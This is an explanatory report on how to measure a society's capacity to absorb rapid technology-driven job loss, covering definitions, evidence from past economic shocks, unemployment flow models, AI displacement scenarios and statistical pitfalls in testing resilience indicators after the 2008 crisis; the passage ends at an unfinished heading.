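# Measuring how well a society can absorb rapid job loss from technology

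## What shock absorption capacity means

Shock absorption capacity is a society's ability to limit the harm a shock does to incomes, health and political order. When technology causes the shock, it takes the form of a wave of job loss, in which many employers stop needing work they used to pay people to do within a few years. During earlier waves of job loss, household incomes and politics stayed fairly steady in some countries and regions but not in others. Researchers mostly study this difference under the name of resilience, a term economists took from ecology and engineering. They try to measure resilience in advance because benefit systems, training programmes and public finances take years to change.

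Two invoice clerks in different countries, both aged 40, could lose their jobs when software replaces their departments and fare very differently. The first has unemployment insurance that pays most of her old wage for a year, savings to cover six months' spending, and several firms within commuting distance that hire people like her. The second worked on a contract that does not qualify for benefits, has two weeks' money, and lives in a town where her old employer was the only large office. The first will probably have some anxious months and then a slightly worse job, while the second may fall behind on the rent, take any job she can find, or give up looking.

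The clerks are invented, but real countries also differ widely. *The Unequal Consequences of Job Loss Across Countries* (Bertheau, Acabbi and colleagues, 2022) followed workers in seven European countries who lost long-held jobs in mass layoffs, and compared each with a similar worker who had not gone through such a layoff. Five years later, earnings were about 10% below their old level in Denmark and Sweden, and about 30% below in Italy, Spain and Portugal. Much of the gap came from people who never got back into work. Displaced workers in the southern countries were 20 percentage points more likely than the comparison group to have no job, compared with about 5 points in Denmark and Sweden. The Spanish data start only in 2007, so the slump that followed may inflate the Spanish figure, but the Italian and Portuguese records go back to the early 1990s and show similar losses.

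These earnings are before tax and exclude unemployment benefits. They reflect how well people in each labour market found new work, but not how they paid their bills in the meantime. Describing the two clerks requires both, so the field has a separate term for each.

### The basic terms

Displacement is the permanent loss of a job because the employer no longer needs the work done. Resignations, dismissals for poor work and temporary layoffs do not count. Bertheau and colleagues used a narrower definition. They counted only workers who had been in the job for at least three years and whose workplace had 50 or more employees and shed at least 30% of them in a year. A cut of that size makes it unlikely that the worker chose to leave.

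Exposure is the share of a job's tasks that a technology could perform or change. It is not a forecast of job loss.

In disaster research, vulnerability means the physical, social, economic and environmental conditions that make people, communities or systems more susceptible to a hazard (United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, *Vulnerability*, 2017). The second clerk's empty bank account and one-employer town made the clerk vulnerable before the software existed.

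Absorption and adaptation are harder to keep apart. *The resilience of EU Member States to the financial and economic crisis* (2018), by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, illustrates the difference with job loss. A person absorbs the loss by living on government transfers or savings through the first spell of unemployment. If the trouble is worse or lasts longer, the person has to adapt, for example by spending less or taking a temporary job below their qualifications. The report calls the next stage transformation, a major change in how the person or society works. A society's adaptive capacity is its ability to adjust over the following years, as when displaced workers move into new kinds of work. The United Nations' definition of resilience, in the *Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction 2015–2030*, covers everything from resisting a hazard to recovering from it. *Societal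 Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) sorts its indicators for AI risks into vulnerability, coping capacity and adaptive capacity.

A country can be good at absorbing job loss without being good at adapting to it, and vice versa. In a region with no vacancies, generous benefits keep incomes up until the benefits run out. Where jobs are easy to find but benefits are low, people get back to work but may run up debts first. Some indicators measure both capacities. Savings can pay a worker's rent in the second month of unemployment and allow them to hold out for a better job in the eighth. Adding an absorption score to an adaptation score therefore counts savings twice if both scores include them.

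### Why exposure scores do not measure harm

Much of the debate about AI and work rests on exposure scores, especially a set that Eloundou and colleagues produced in 2023. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a task counts as exposed in this set if a language-model tool would cut the time it takes by at least half with no loss of quality. Human and AI raters judged the tasks in a US government database of occupations, and Eloundou's team added up the results for each occupation. The team estimated that 80% of American workers have jobs with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% have jobs with at least half exposed.

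A figure like that is several steps removed from a household in trouble, and the figure itself is unstable. Lund and colleagues report a replication in which Yin and colleagues applied the same scoring rules with three newer AI models as raters. The resulting average exposure levels differed by a factor of 3.6, and the raters disagreed most about supervisory jobs and jobs that mix mental and physical work.

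Even a perfect score would show only what AI can do, not how employers would use it. Dominski and Lee (2025), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, point out that adoption depends on the choices of workers and firms, and that AI that handles only some of a worker's tasks may free that worker to concentrate on the rest. The same score can also mean different things within one occupation. Junior staff tend to do a narrower set of tasks than their senior colleagues, so AI may cover most of a junior employee's work but only a small part of a senior employee's.

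Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, estimated how well workers in 356 occupations, covering about 96% of the US workforce, could adapt to losing their jobs. They scored each occupation on its workers' liquid wealth, how far their skills transfer to other jobs, how densely suitable jobs cluster where they live, and how many of them are 55 or older. More exposed occupations tended to have higher adaptive capacity, with a correlation of 0.50. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million were in occupations with above-median adaptive capacity. Another 6.1 million, mostly in clerical and administrative work, were in occupations that combined high exposure with adaptive capacity in the bottom quarter. A government that allocated help by exposure alone would therefore spend much of it on professionals with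 savings.

The index has its own weaknesses. It scores occupations, so a software developer with no savings gets the same score as one with plenty. It also draws on studies of people who lost their jobs while most others with the same skills kept theirs. If a large share of an occupation's jobs disappear at once, thousands of people with the same transferable skills will apply for the same vacancies, and some of those may be in occupations that AI is also shrinking.

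Exposure scores can still give a rough idea of where jobs may disappear. Lund and colleagues cite work by Frank, Ahn and Moro in which single scores predicted unemployment risk poorly, but a weighted combination of several explained about 30% of the variation between occupations. However, the scores don't measure how losing those jobs would affect the people who held them.

### Capacity of what, against what, over what period

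Ecologists ran into the measurement problem earlier. In *From Metaphor to Measurement* (2001), Carpenter, Walker and colleagues argued that resilience can be measured only for a specific system, disturbance and time scale. One of their examples was a clear lake surrounded by farms. A pulse of phosphorus from the fields can turn the water permanently murky, and the size of the pulse the lake can absorb depends on how much phosphorus has already settled in its bed. That phosphorus builds up slowly, and the water can look much the same while the lake's capacity to absorb more shrinks. Household savings and public debt plausibly affect a society's capacity in a similar way, and a low unemployment rate in a good year reveals little about either.

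The system can be a person, a region or a country, and the results can differ between them. Carpenter and colleagues note that a region in drought often survives only because the state sends in resources. Similarly, households in a former steel town can cope on pensions and transfers paid for by the rest of the country, even though the town's economy is not coping. A state can support one such town, or twenty, but it may not be able to support most of its regions at once. Comparisons between regions also depend on whether one measures the share of vulnerable workers or their number. Manning and Aguirre found the highest concentrations of exposed workers with low adaptive capacity in college towns and state capitals of the Mountain West and Midwest, but the largest numbers of them in big cities.

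The kind of shock matters because a protection that works against one kind may not work against another. *How resilient are the European regions?* (Benczúr, Joossens and colleagues, 2020) lists this among the reasons resilience has been hard to turn into a policy target. Furlough schemes, for example, pay employers to keep idle staff employed, which is sensible when a restaurant has to close for three months. They do little for a clerk whose work has gone for good, and may even delay her search for another job.

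The Joint Research Centre compared how EU countries came through the crisis that began in 2007 and found that their ranking depended on whether it looked at the short or the medium run. Germany and Poland did well in both. Bulgaria and the Baltic states looked worse at first and better later. In Lithuania, unemployment passed 18% in 2010 but had fallen to 7% by the time of the 2018 report. Benczúr and colleagues found that the ranking of regions also changed with the period. A country can also reduce disruption now in ways that cause trouble later, for instance by moving displaced workers into early retirement that it cannot afford for long.

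### Which outcomes count as coping

Measuring absorption capacity also requires deciding what counts as coping. The usual candidates are disposable income (what households have after paying taxes and receiving benefits), employment, mortality, the state of public services, and votes and unrest. A society can do well on one of these and badly on another.

Income and employment diverge most easily. Where benefits are high, disposable income can hold steady while employment collapses. Public services may fail later, since a town that loses its main employer loses tax revenue just as more of its residents need help. Votes are hard to score because a swing against the government may be a symptom of breakdown or may be voters holding the government to account. Political violence and refusals to accept an election result are less ambiguous signs of breakdown.

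*Lives versus Livelihoods* (Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and colleagues, 2025) compares American areas that the Great Recession hit harder with those it hit less hard. It estimates that a rise in unemployment as large as the one in that recession lowered the age-adjusted yearly death rate by 2.3% for at least ten years. The gains went mainly to people with no more than a high-school education. Yet research that Manning and Aguirre review finds higher mortality among workers who lose their jobs. *Lives versus Livelihoods* attributes the fall in deaths mainly to side effects of lower economic activity, including cleaner air. Everyone in an area breathes that air, but only some people lose their jobs, so overall mortality can fall even as it rises among displaced workers. There is little reason to expect a similar fall when AI causes the job losses, because automation can remove jobs while output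 and the resulting pollution keep growing.

The choice of outcomes also affected how resilient countries appeared in the Joint Research Centre's comparison. When the researchers added social variables such as exclusion, happiness, health spending and wages to the economic ones, Bulgaria appeared more resilient and Hungary less. Across the EU, countries improved on their pre-crisis position more often in output, consumption and income than in happiness, inequality or the share of young people outside work and education. An analyst who picks the outcomes after seeing the data can therefore make almost any government look good, so analysts have to choose the outcomes before they see the data.

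### Why the evidence comes from past shocks

Ideally the evidence would come from AI itself, but there is very little of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, defines resilience as a society's ability to resist a shock, absorb it, recover and then adapt. It found little concrete evidence that most resilience measures work in an AI context. For job loss, it lists unemployment insurance and training partnerships as possible means of absorption, and reskilling programmes as a means of recovery. It doesn't estimate the effects of these measures, and studies of retraining have given mixed results. Data on which occupations actually use AI are scarce, especially outside the United States. The two national studies of total employment cited in the report, from Denmark and the United States, found no discernible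 effect from AI.

Benczúr and colleagues observe that resilience becomes visible only after a shock. No country has yet come through mass job displacement by AI, so the main evidence is from earlier shocks. Those shocks hit other people in other jobs, so they don't show who would lose work to AI. They may still show how well institutions would cope, because a benefit office has to process a claim whether the job was lost to a foreign factory or to software. Most of the evidence comes from four episodes.

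The China trade shock was the surge of Chinese manufactured goods into richer countries from the 1990s until about 2010. It sped up after China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001. The losses fell on particular factory towns and were mostly permanent, while consumers everywhere gained from cheaper goods.

Deindustrialization is the long decline of mining and factory employment in North America and western Europe, which was most severe in the 1970s and 1980s. Because it began so long ago, researchers can follow its effects on coal, steel and car towns into the next generation.

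The 2008 crisis started in American finance in 2007 and had grown into a government-debt crisis in parts of the EU by 2010. According to the Joint Research Centre, EU output fell 4.4% in 2009, but unemployment did not peak until 2013, when it reached 11%.

The pandemic closed workplaces across most of the world from March 2020, and US unemployment reached almost 15% that April. The episode is a good test of how fast governments can get money to people. Most of the jobs came back within about two years, though, so we can learn little from it about how displaced workers find new occupations.

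## Specifying the shock: size, speed, reach and duration

Before testing a benefit system or a budget against rapid job loss, an analyst has to quantify the loss. A first attempt needs only to specify how many jobs disappear, over how many months, in which places and occupations, and how many return. For example, an analyst might specify that five million US jobs disappear over 36 months, that half are in clerical and customer-service work, that the losses are spread around the country according to where the affected workers live, and that none of the jobs return. An official could then estimate how many benefit claims each office would receive each month.

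A count of job losses needs to be defined as gross or net. If a retailer cuts 10,000 checkout jobs and hires 8,000 warehouse workers, the gross loss is 10,000 and the net loss is 2,000. Benefit offices deal with close to the gross figure, while income-tax revenue depends more on the net one. The count also needs a baseline, since some of the jobs would have gone anyway. US manufacturing employment fell from 17.2 million in 1999 to 11.4 million in 2011, according to *Import Competition and the Great U.S. Employment Sag* (2014), a research summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. But the underlying study by Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, *Import Competition and the Great US Employment Sag of the 2000s* (2016), attributes only 2.0 to 2.4 million net job losses to Chinese imports, including some outside manufacturing.

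The table below describes three past shocks in these terms. The British figures are round numbers and cover every cause of the decline, from imports to automation. The spring 2020 figure adds the March and April losses in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Payroll employment down 20.5 million in April 2020*.

| Shock | Jobs lost | Period and average pace | Places and occupations | Did the jobs return? |
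|---|---|---|---|---|
| China trade shock, US | 2.0–2.4 million (net) | 1999–2011; 14,000–17,000 a month | Factory towns; manufacturing and its suppliers | Mostly not |
| Manufacturing decline, Britain | About 6 million, or two-thirds of the total | Mid-1960s to mid-2010s; about 10,000 a month, fastest in the early 1980s | Industrial towns in northern England, the Midlands, Scotland and Wales | No |
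| Spring 2020, US | 21.4 million | Two months, nearly all in April | Nationwide; worst in leisure and hospitality | Mostly, within about two years |

Britain's workforce was roughly a fifth the size of America's, so its losses were by far the heavier of the two slow declines.

### Why the fastest shock did less lasting damage

In April 2020, the US lost jobs at more than 1,200 times the average monthly pace of the China trade shock. Most of the jobs lost that April came back, but many factory towns never replaced the jobs they lost in the trade shock.

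The main reason is that most people who stopped work in 2020 still had an employer. In April, 18.1 million unemployed people were on temporary layoff, while the number who had lost their jobs permanently rose by only 544,000, to 2.0 million, according to the official release reprinted in InBusinessPHX's *Unemployment Rate at 14.7%, U.S. Lost a Record 20.5 Million Jobs*. Erica Groshen, a former head of the statistics bureau, looked at a broader group, everyone whose work had stopped or shrunk, and found that 79% kept a tie to their employer, as the LMI Institute's *Observations on the Historic April Unemployment Rate* reports. When a restaurant reopened, it could call back the same cook, who did not have to search, retrain or move. But a furniture factory that had lost its customers to a Chinese supplier had no reason to reopen. In the industries most exposed to Chinese competition, rapid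 job losses continued even after the competitive pressure eased, according to the NBER summary.

Most of the unemployed in April 2020 were on temporary layoff, so very little of the shock was displacement at first, though some of the layoffs later became permanent. The federal government also spent heavily on support that year, and the table cannot be used to separate the effect of that money from the effect of workers' surviving ties to their employers.

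The comparison also does not show that speed is harmless, because none of the three shocks was both fast and permanent, the combination that worries people about AI. The job losses of spring 2020 were fast but mostly temporary, and those in the two industrial declines were slow and mostly permanent.

### From job losses to an unemployment rate

Economists often convert job losses into unemployment with a model of two flows. Each month a share *s* of employed people lose their jobs, and a share *f* of unemployed people find one. If *E* people are employed and *U* are unemployed, then *sE* people enter unemployment each month and *fU* leave it. Unemployment settles where the two flows are equal, at *sE* = *fU*. Rearranging that gives the unemployment rate, *u* = *U*/(*E* + *U*), as

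*u* = *s*/(*s* + *f*).

| Case | *s* | *f* | Unemployment rate | Average spell (1/*f*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal times | 1.0% | 24% | 4.0% | 4.2 months |
| More job loss | 1.5% | 24% | 5.9% | 4.2 months |
| Slower hiring | 1.0% | 16% | 5.9% | 6.3 months |
| Both | 1.5% | 16% | 8.6% | 6.3 months |

The starting values are close to American ones. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, uses a monthly job-separation rate of 0.92% and a monthly job-finding rate of 23% for normal times, which gives an unemployment rate of 3.8%.

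More job loss and slower hiring produce the same unemployment rate here, but they require different preparations. With more job loss, 50% more people pass through unemployment each month, so benefit offices need staff. With slower hiring, fewer people lose their jobs but each waits about two months longer, so the duration of benefits matters more. Either change alone adds 1.9 percentage points to the unemployment rate, but the two compound and together add 4.6.

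The formula gives the level unemployment reaches if *s* and *f* stay at their new values, but even an enormous one-off loss of jobs can fade if hiring recovers. Suppose unemployment jumps from 4% to 14% in one month, and both rates then return to normal. Because *s* + *f* is 25%, the excess over 4% shrinks by a quarter each month, and after a year unemployment is about 4.3%. The recovery from April 2020 was slower, partly because many workplaces stayed shut.

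The model's largest omission is people who leave the labour force. Someone who gives up looking for work no longer counts as unemployed, so the unemployment rate falls as it would if she had found a job. *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) cites data on insured American workers who had been unemployed for at least 26 weeks in 2007–11. In an average month, 7.8% of them found work and 9.3% left the labour force. Counting everyone who left unemployment as having found work would put *f* at 17%, more than double its true value for this group. A test therefore needs to track the share of all adults in work as well as the unemployment rate.

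The model also leaves out wages, hours and location, and it assumes everyone has the same chance of finding work, however long they have been looking. It treats *s* and *f* as independent, though a large wave of job loss may reduce *f* because more people compete for the same vacancies and training places.

### When displacement outruns retraining

In Levy Yeyati's model, AI eventually automates 35% of work, and only the speed of adoption varies. On the slower path, adoption takes 14.6 years to go from 10% to 90% of its final level, and job losses peak at 2.6% of the workforce a year. On the faster path, adoption takes 4.4 years and job losses peak at almost 9% a year.

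Displaced workers then need retraining or other help before they can take new jobs, and the system can handle only so many at once. The number who complete the move each year is

*Z*(1 − e^(−*ρU*/*Z*)),

where *U* is the number of people waiting, *Z* is the most the system can process in a year, and *ρ* is the rate at which people would finish if there were no queue. Levy Yeyati sets *ρ* at 1.26 a year from US training records, which means a little under ten months per person. When few people are waiting, the formula gives roughly *ρU*, so everyone moves at that normal speed. As the queue grows, the total approaches *Z* and each person's wait lengthens. Some people then leave for early retirement or disability benefits.

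With capacity *Z* set at 2.6% of the workforce a year, the share of displaced workers who permanently leave the labour force rises from 8% on the slower path to 26% on the faster one. With half that capacity, the share rises from 24% to 45%. Each extra person in the queue delays the others, and at the peak of the slower path, one more displaced worker costs the rest the equivalent of 1.29 years of average earnings in present value.

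These results come from a model, and no country has yet gone through the faster path. The 8% starting point comes from a US survey of displaced workers, but the capacity figures are assumptions, and Levy Yeyati does not estimate what any real country could handle. Still, a specification that gives the total number of jobs lost, but not over how many months, could describe either path.

### Fast and slow technological transitions

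Workers may also be slow to move because the growing jobs require skills they do not have. *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions* (Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar, 2024) compares two waves of innovation in the United States, electricity and assembly lines in manufacturing from 1900 and information and communication technology from 1980. It scores each occupation by how many of its workers were in the industries that used the new technology most, then uses census data on men to test whether employment and pay grew faster in high-scoring occupations than in the rest over about 40 years.

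After 1900, employment in the high-scoring occupations grew quickly within two decades, and older and younger workers moved into them to a similar extent. After 1980, relative pay in those occupations rose fast, but relative employment did not grow for 20 years, and its later growth came entirely from younger workers.

Adão and colleagues attribute much of the difference to skills. In 1900 many people already did tasks fairly similar to those in the expanding factory trades. The expanding occupations of the 1980s included scientists, managers and instructors, whose tasks differed more from the work older people elsewhere were doing. Adjustment therefore depended on young people training for the new jobs and older people retiring. The study covers only two episodes, the first of which included a world war and the Great Depression, and it follows who entered growing occupations, not what happened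 to people who had lost their jobs. But it gives a reason to specify which jobs are likely to grow as well as which will disappear, because the difference in skills between them affects how long the harm lasts.

### Low, middle and high scenarios for AI

Korinek and colleagues set out three scenarios for the US up to the start of 2030. They divide jobs into cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work) and all others. The job counts in the table are their percentages applied to a workforce of about 165 million.

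| Scenario | Share of tasks AI affects | Change in cognitive employment since mid-2026 | Approximate number of jobs | Unemployment, cognitive workers | Unemployment, all workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest (low) | 4% | −0.5% | 0.5 million | 2.9% | 3.9% |
| Substantial (middle) | 12% | −3.9% | 4 million | 4.5% | 4.6% |
| Extreme (high) | 30% | −21.5% | 22 million | 17.9% | 11.9% |

The middle scenario removes nearly twice as many jobs as the China trade shock did, in less than a third of the time. Overall unemployment rises by less than a percentage point, because employment in the other occupations grows. The high scenario removes about as many jobs as the US lost in spring 2020, but over three and a half years and with little prospect of workers being recalled. The historical table has no case that is both fast and permanent.

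The scenarios also differ in how much AI replaces workers and how many new tasks it creates for them. In the low scenario, half of AI use replaces a worker's effort and the rest assists it, and one new human task appears for every two that AI automates. In the high scenario, 90% of use is replacement and no new tasks appear. A shock specified only in jobs could miss nearly all of the harm from lower wages. If cognitive wages in the high scenario fell immediately to the level that would keep people employed, overall unemployment would be only 3.1%, but those wages would be 42% lower than without AI.

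Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios. They also leave out recessions, regional differences and the fall in spending when people lose their wages. At least the last of these could make the high case worse.

Economists expect a milder shock than Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who warned in 2025 of unemployment between 10% and 20% within five years. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI specialists, skilled forecasters and the public between October 2025 and February 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, economists gave a 47% chance to moderate AI progress by 2030 and 14% to rapid progress, in which AI outperforms people at most tasks. Even with rapid progress, they expected unemployment of about 6%. But they also expected the share of adults in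 the labour force to fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 59.1% in 2030, which the unemployment rate would not show. The survey found that experts disagreed less about how fast AI would improve than about what very capable AI would do to the economy.

Goldman Sachs economist Joseph Briggs expects AI to displace up to 9% of US workers, or about 15 million people, over a decade (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). Spread evenly over ten years, that is 125,000 people a month, which would raise *s* in the flow model from 1% to about 1.08% and unemployment from 4.0% to 4.3%. The same 15 million losses over three years would raise unemployment to 5.0%, or to 7.3% if *f* also fell to 16%.

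### Gradual adoption or rapid displacement

The case for expecting gradual adoption rests mainly on history. Chicago Booth's *Are We Facing an AI Nightmare?* notes that automatic telephone exchanges were possible in the 1920s, but human operators kept working in the United States for decades. Economists in the forecasting survey pointed to the similarly slow adoption of electricity, cars and personal computers, and added that power plants and data centres take years to build. Berger (2026), in *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, expects change to take years and probably decades, though individual occupations may change quickly.

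Recent data also fit this view. In late 2025 only 18% of US firms used AI, according to a Census Bureau survey that Korinek and colleagues cite. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, saw no significant effect on the US labour market in July 2026, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*. But almost all the divergence between the three scenarios, which McCrory co-wrote, comes after 2027, so small effects in 2026 would be expected in the high scenario as well as the low one.

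One argument for rapid displacement is that workplaces have adopted generative AI faster than they adopted personal computers. There is also an early sign among young workers. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed US occupations fell 13% relative to other workers, according to Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (cited by Karger and colleagues). A Danish study found a similar decline but no link to whether firms had adopted AI, so something else may explain at least part of the decline. *Economists, Tech Leaders Warn AI Could Bring 'Large-Scale Job Displacement'* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that a group of economists and technology leaders publicly warned of such displacement in July 2026. Their warning shows that the concern extends beyond AI companies, but it is not evidence about timing.

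Briggs's historical work suggests that displacement could be rapid even if adoption is gradual. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerical work and machine operation, held steady while the economy grew, fell sharply in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and did not recover afterwards. Across 25 occupations that earlier technologies disrupted, employment fell by an extra 4% over five years for each percentage point that national unemployment rose. Firms may therefore adopt AI for years without many layoffs, then all cut jobs at the same time when sales fall. That would raise *s* just as a recession was lowering *f*, so a test of AI displacement should include a version that begins in a recession.

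### How an AI shock may differ from earlier ones

The China trade shock and deindustrialization mainly hit factory workers. AI's effects so far fall mostly on cognitive occupations, which employ 62.4% of American workers. According to an Anthropic study summarised by the technology vendor Digital Applied (2026), the most exposed workers earn about 47% more than unexposed workers, and 17.4% of them have graduate degrees, compared with 4.5% of the unexposed. Many of the most exposed workers would have savings to fall back on, but most of the clerical workers whom Manning and Aguirre identified as both exposed and poorly placed to adapt would not.

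The losses may also spread across more places, because nearly every city has accounts departments, insurers and government offices, while most towns have no furniture factory. A national government would then have fewer healthy regions whose taxes could support the others. It is uncertain how evenly AI job losses would spread, so a test should include both a concentrated and a widespread version.

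Retraining could be harder as well. In Korinek and colleagues' figures for 2010–19, 81% of unemployed people from cognitive occupations who found work took another cognitive job. Among managers and professionals, the share was 90%. Those are the occupations AI affects most. *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies* (2025) estimates that, because automation and AI tend to hit occupations with similar skills, about 40% of the relative change in demand for an occupation's labour passes through to its wages. Workers can escape only part of the fall by moving to a similar occupation. A bookkeeper who retrains in payroll might find that the same software has reduced demand there too. Becoming an electrician might be safer, but the training takes years, and few people have made that kind of move.

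## Testing whether an indicator predicted how countries coped

Researchers have proposed hundreds of indicators of how well a society would cope with a shock, from benefit spending to trust in strangers. Many rest on expert judgement alone. To test an indicator, an analyst takes its value in each country before a past shock, measures how each country fared afterwards, and checks whether the countries with better values suffered less.

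Anyone can run this test on public data in an afternoon, so it is easy to try many indicators. With enough tries, some will match the past by chance.

### Searching for predictors after the 2008 crisis

Lucia Alessi and her colleagues at the Joint Research Centre ran the test on the 28 countries then in the EU. They first chose 34 outcome variables from a list of about 100. Thirteen were economic or financial, such as output, unemployment, government debt and house prices. The others were mostly social, such as income inequality, self-reported health, happiness and trust in the legal system.

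They then calculated four measures for each variable in each country, taking 2007 as the last year before the crisis. The example in the table is invented.

| Measure | Comparison | Example: unemployment of 5% in 2007, 13% at its worst, 8% in 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Impact | Worst value after 2007 against 2007 | 8 points worse |
| Recovery | Latest value against the worst | 5 points better |
| Medium run | Latest value against 2007 | 3 points worse |
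| Bounce forward | +1 if the latest value beats 2007 by more than the variable's normal pre-crisis fluctuation, −1 if it falls short by more than that, otherwise 0 | −1, if unemployment normally fluctuated by less than 3 points |

Unemployment and happiness are measured in different units, so the researchers converted the first three measures to z-scores before averaging them. A z-score is a country's value minus the average for all countries, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the countries differ. Suppose unemployment rose by an average of five points across countries, with a standard deviation of three. A country where it rose by eight points scores −1, which is negative because a bigger rise is worse. A country's overall score is the average of its z-scores across the 34 variables. For bounce forward, the researchers averaged the +1s, 0s and −1s instead.

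Medium-run scores ranged from −1.19 in Greece and −1.12 in Cyprus to 0.70 in Malta. Ireland fell a long way, recovered strongly and finished close to the average, at −0.05. These scores only compare countries with each other, so some countries would still have scored above zero even if a crisis had devastated the whole of Europe.

The researchers then tested about 200 candidate predictors, including types of public spending, school results, corruption, gender equality, debt and the ease of doing business. They averaged each one over several years and measured how well it accounted for the differences between countries, first alone and then paired with another. They left recovery out of their main results because a country that had barely suffered had little to recover from.

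| Outcome | Best single predictor | Years of the predictor's data | Share of variation explained | Useless indicators, out of 200, that would do as well by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact | Spending on social protection, as a share of GDP | 2000–07 | 30% | 0.3 |
| Medium run | Political stability | 2008–10 | 18% | 3 |
| Bounce forward | Perception that pay reflects productivity | 2008–10 | 28% | 0.4 |

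The last column follows from the published results if all 28 countries had data.

The Joint Research Centre's *What does a resilient country look like?* found that countries that spent more on social protection (pensions, unemployment benefits and similar support) before the crisis tended to suffer a smaller initial impact. Germany, Austria, France and Sweden all fit this pattern. Each extra percentage point of GDP spent went with an impact score 0.07 higher, where a higher score means a smaller impact. Two other indicators predicted the impact nearly as well: slow growth in labour costs and the net international investment position, which is what a country's residents own abroad minus what they owe to foreigners.

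The political stability score reflects how likely observers think it is that violence or unconstitutional means will destabilise the government. The three leading predictors of bouncing forward all concerned the business environment. The link between pay and productivity ranked first, followed by the accountability of company boards and the strength of local competition. All three were measured by perceptions reported in a World Economic Forum survey.

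Some plausible indicators had little or no relationship with resilience, including government effectiveness, control of corruption, educational attainment and the income stabilisation coefficient. This coefficient is the share of a fall in market income that taxes and benefits offset without any new law. It ranged from about 20% in Bulgaria to 44% in Austria, yet Bulgaria came through the crisis with some of the best scores in the EU.

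That result is only weak evidence against the idea that automatic benefits help a society absorb a shock. The outcome was an average of 34 variables, including share prices and research spending, and taxes and benefits could have steadied only a few of them. The test did not measure whether a higher coefficient protected household incomes, which is its purpose.

### How many indicators would pass by chance

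By convention, a result is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. About ten of 200 useless indicators will therefore pass this test (200 × 0.05 = 10). If the indicators are independent, the probability that none passes is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 28,500.

Real indicators are correlated. For example, countries with good schools also tend to have less corruption. The average number of false passes is still ten, but they come in clusters, so a single fluke can look like several findings that support each other.

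Chance correlations tend to be larger when there are few countries. With 28 countries, two unrelated variables will show a correlation of at least 0.37, positive or negative, about 5% of the time. One or two extreme cases can also determine the result. Greece and Cyprus had much worse medium-run scores than any other country (Croatia came next, at −0.61), so any indicator that happened to separate those two from the rest was more likely to appear predictive.

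The evidence that political stability predicted how countries coped is weak, because about three of 200 useless indicators would do equally well by chance. The last of the report's eight best medium-run predictors has a p-value of 0.04, meaning that a useless indicator would do that well 4% of the time, or about eight times in 200. The researchers left out some results they did not consider meaningful, so the comparison is rough, but the list looks much like what chance would produce.

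The evidence for social protection spending is stronger but not conclusive. Its p-value is about 0.0015, and there is roughly a one-in-four chance that the best of 200 independent useless indicators would match it. The Bonferroni correction, the strictest common safeguard, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.00025 for 200 tests. The p-value for social spending is above that threshold. Even this correction is too lenient here, because the researchers also tried several outcome measures and averaging periods.

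Benefit spending may still be a useful indicator even though it missed the threshold. Benefits replace lost wages, so even before anyone looked at these data, economists had good reason to expect spending on them to soften a crisis. They had no such reason to expect an index of corporate boards to predict how countries coped. If the researchers had named benefit spending in advance as their only candidate, it would have passed easily.

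### Separating capacity from the size of the shock

Suppose unemployment rises by two points in two countries, but exports have fallen by 10% in one and 2% in the other. The first country has absorbed a much larger shock, but both get the same impact score for unemployment.

The Joint Research Centre treated the crisis as a single shock that struck every country at once. The researchers knew that housing bubbles or foreign debt left some countries more exposed than others, but they could not measure the size of each country's shock. They reasoned that a government benefits whether it avoids a shock or absorbs it. The difference matters for predicting the effects of AI, because a country that suffered little in 2008 thanks to cautious bank lending gets no protection from that when software replaces its clerks.

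High social spending may partly have been a sign of less exposure. When the researchers tested it together with growth in labour costs, a warning sign of an overheating economy, its coefficient fell from 0.07 to 0.04 and its p-value rose to 0.07. When they tested it with the international investment position, the coefficient was 0.05. The relationship kept the same direction in both tests but was up to two-fifths weaker.

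The data for the other two successful indicators, political stability and pay, come from 2008–10, when the crisis had already begun. They could reflect the crisis's effects, so these two results are not clean tests of prediction. Greece, for example, had violent protests in 2010 that were at least partly a result of the crisis. Similarly, managers in a growing economy may view the way pay is set more positively.

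Benczúr and colleagues repeated the exercise for 253 regions in 20 of the countries, with 24 outcomes and 280 candidate predictors. Private credit was now the most reliable predictor. Regions where households and firms had borrowed heavily before the crisis did worse on the impact, medium-run and bounce-forward measures. Social spending, this time excluding pensions, was not significant in the basic model and only marginally significant in an alternative one.

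For testing national indicators, the 253 regions were effectively a sample of 20 countries, which is smaller than a sample of 28 countries. A national figure such as benefit spending is the same for every region in a country, and between 79% and 85% of the variation in regional scores was between countries.

In the basic model of the regional data, regions with a wide gap between men's and women's employment suffered a worse impact. Much of that result came from Greek and Spanish regions, most of which had both a wide gap and a severe crisis. When Benczúr and colleagues compared regions only with others in the same country, the coefficient shrank from −0.018 to −0.003 and was no longer significant, so the gap had mainly reflected whether a region was in Greece or Spain. In these comparisons, all the regional characteristics together explained only 1% to 6% of the differences.

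### The Global Health Security Index

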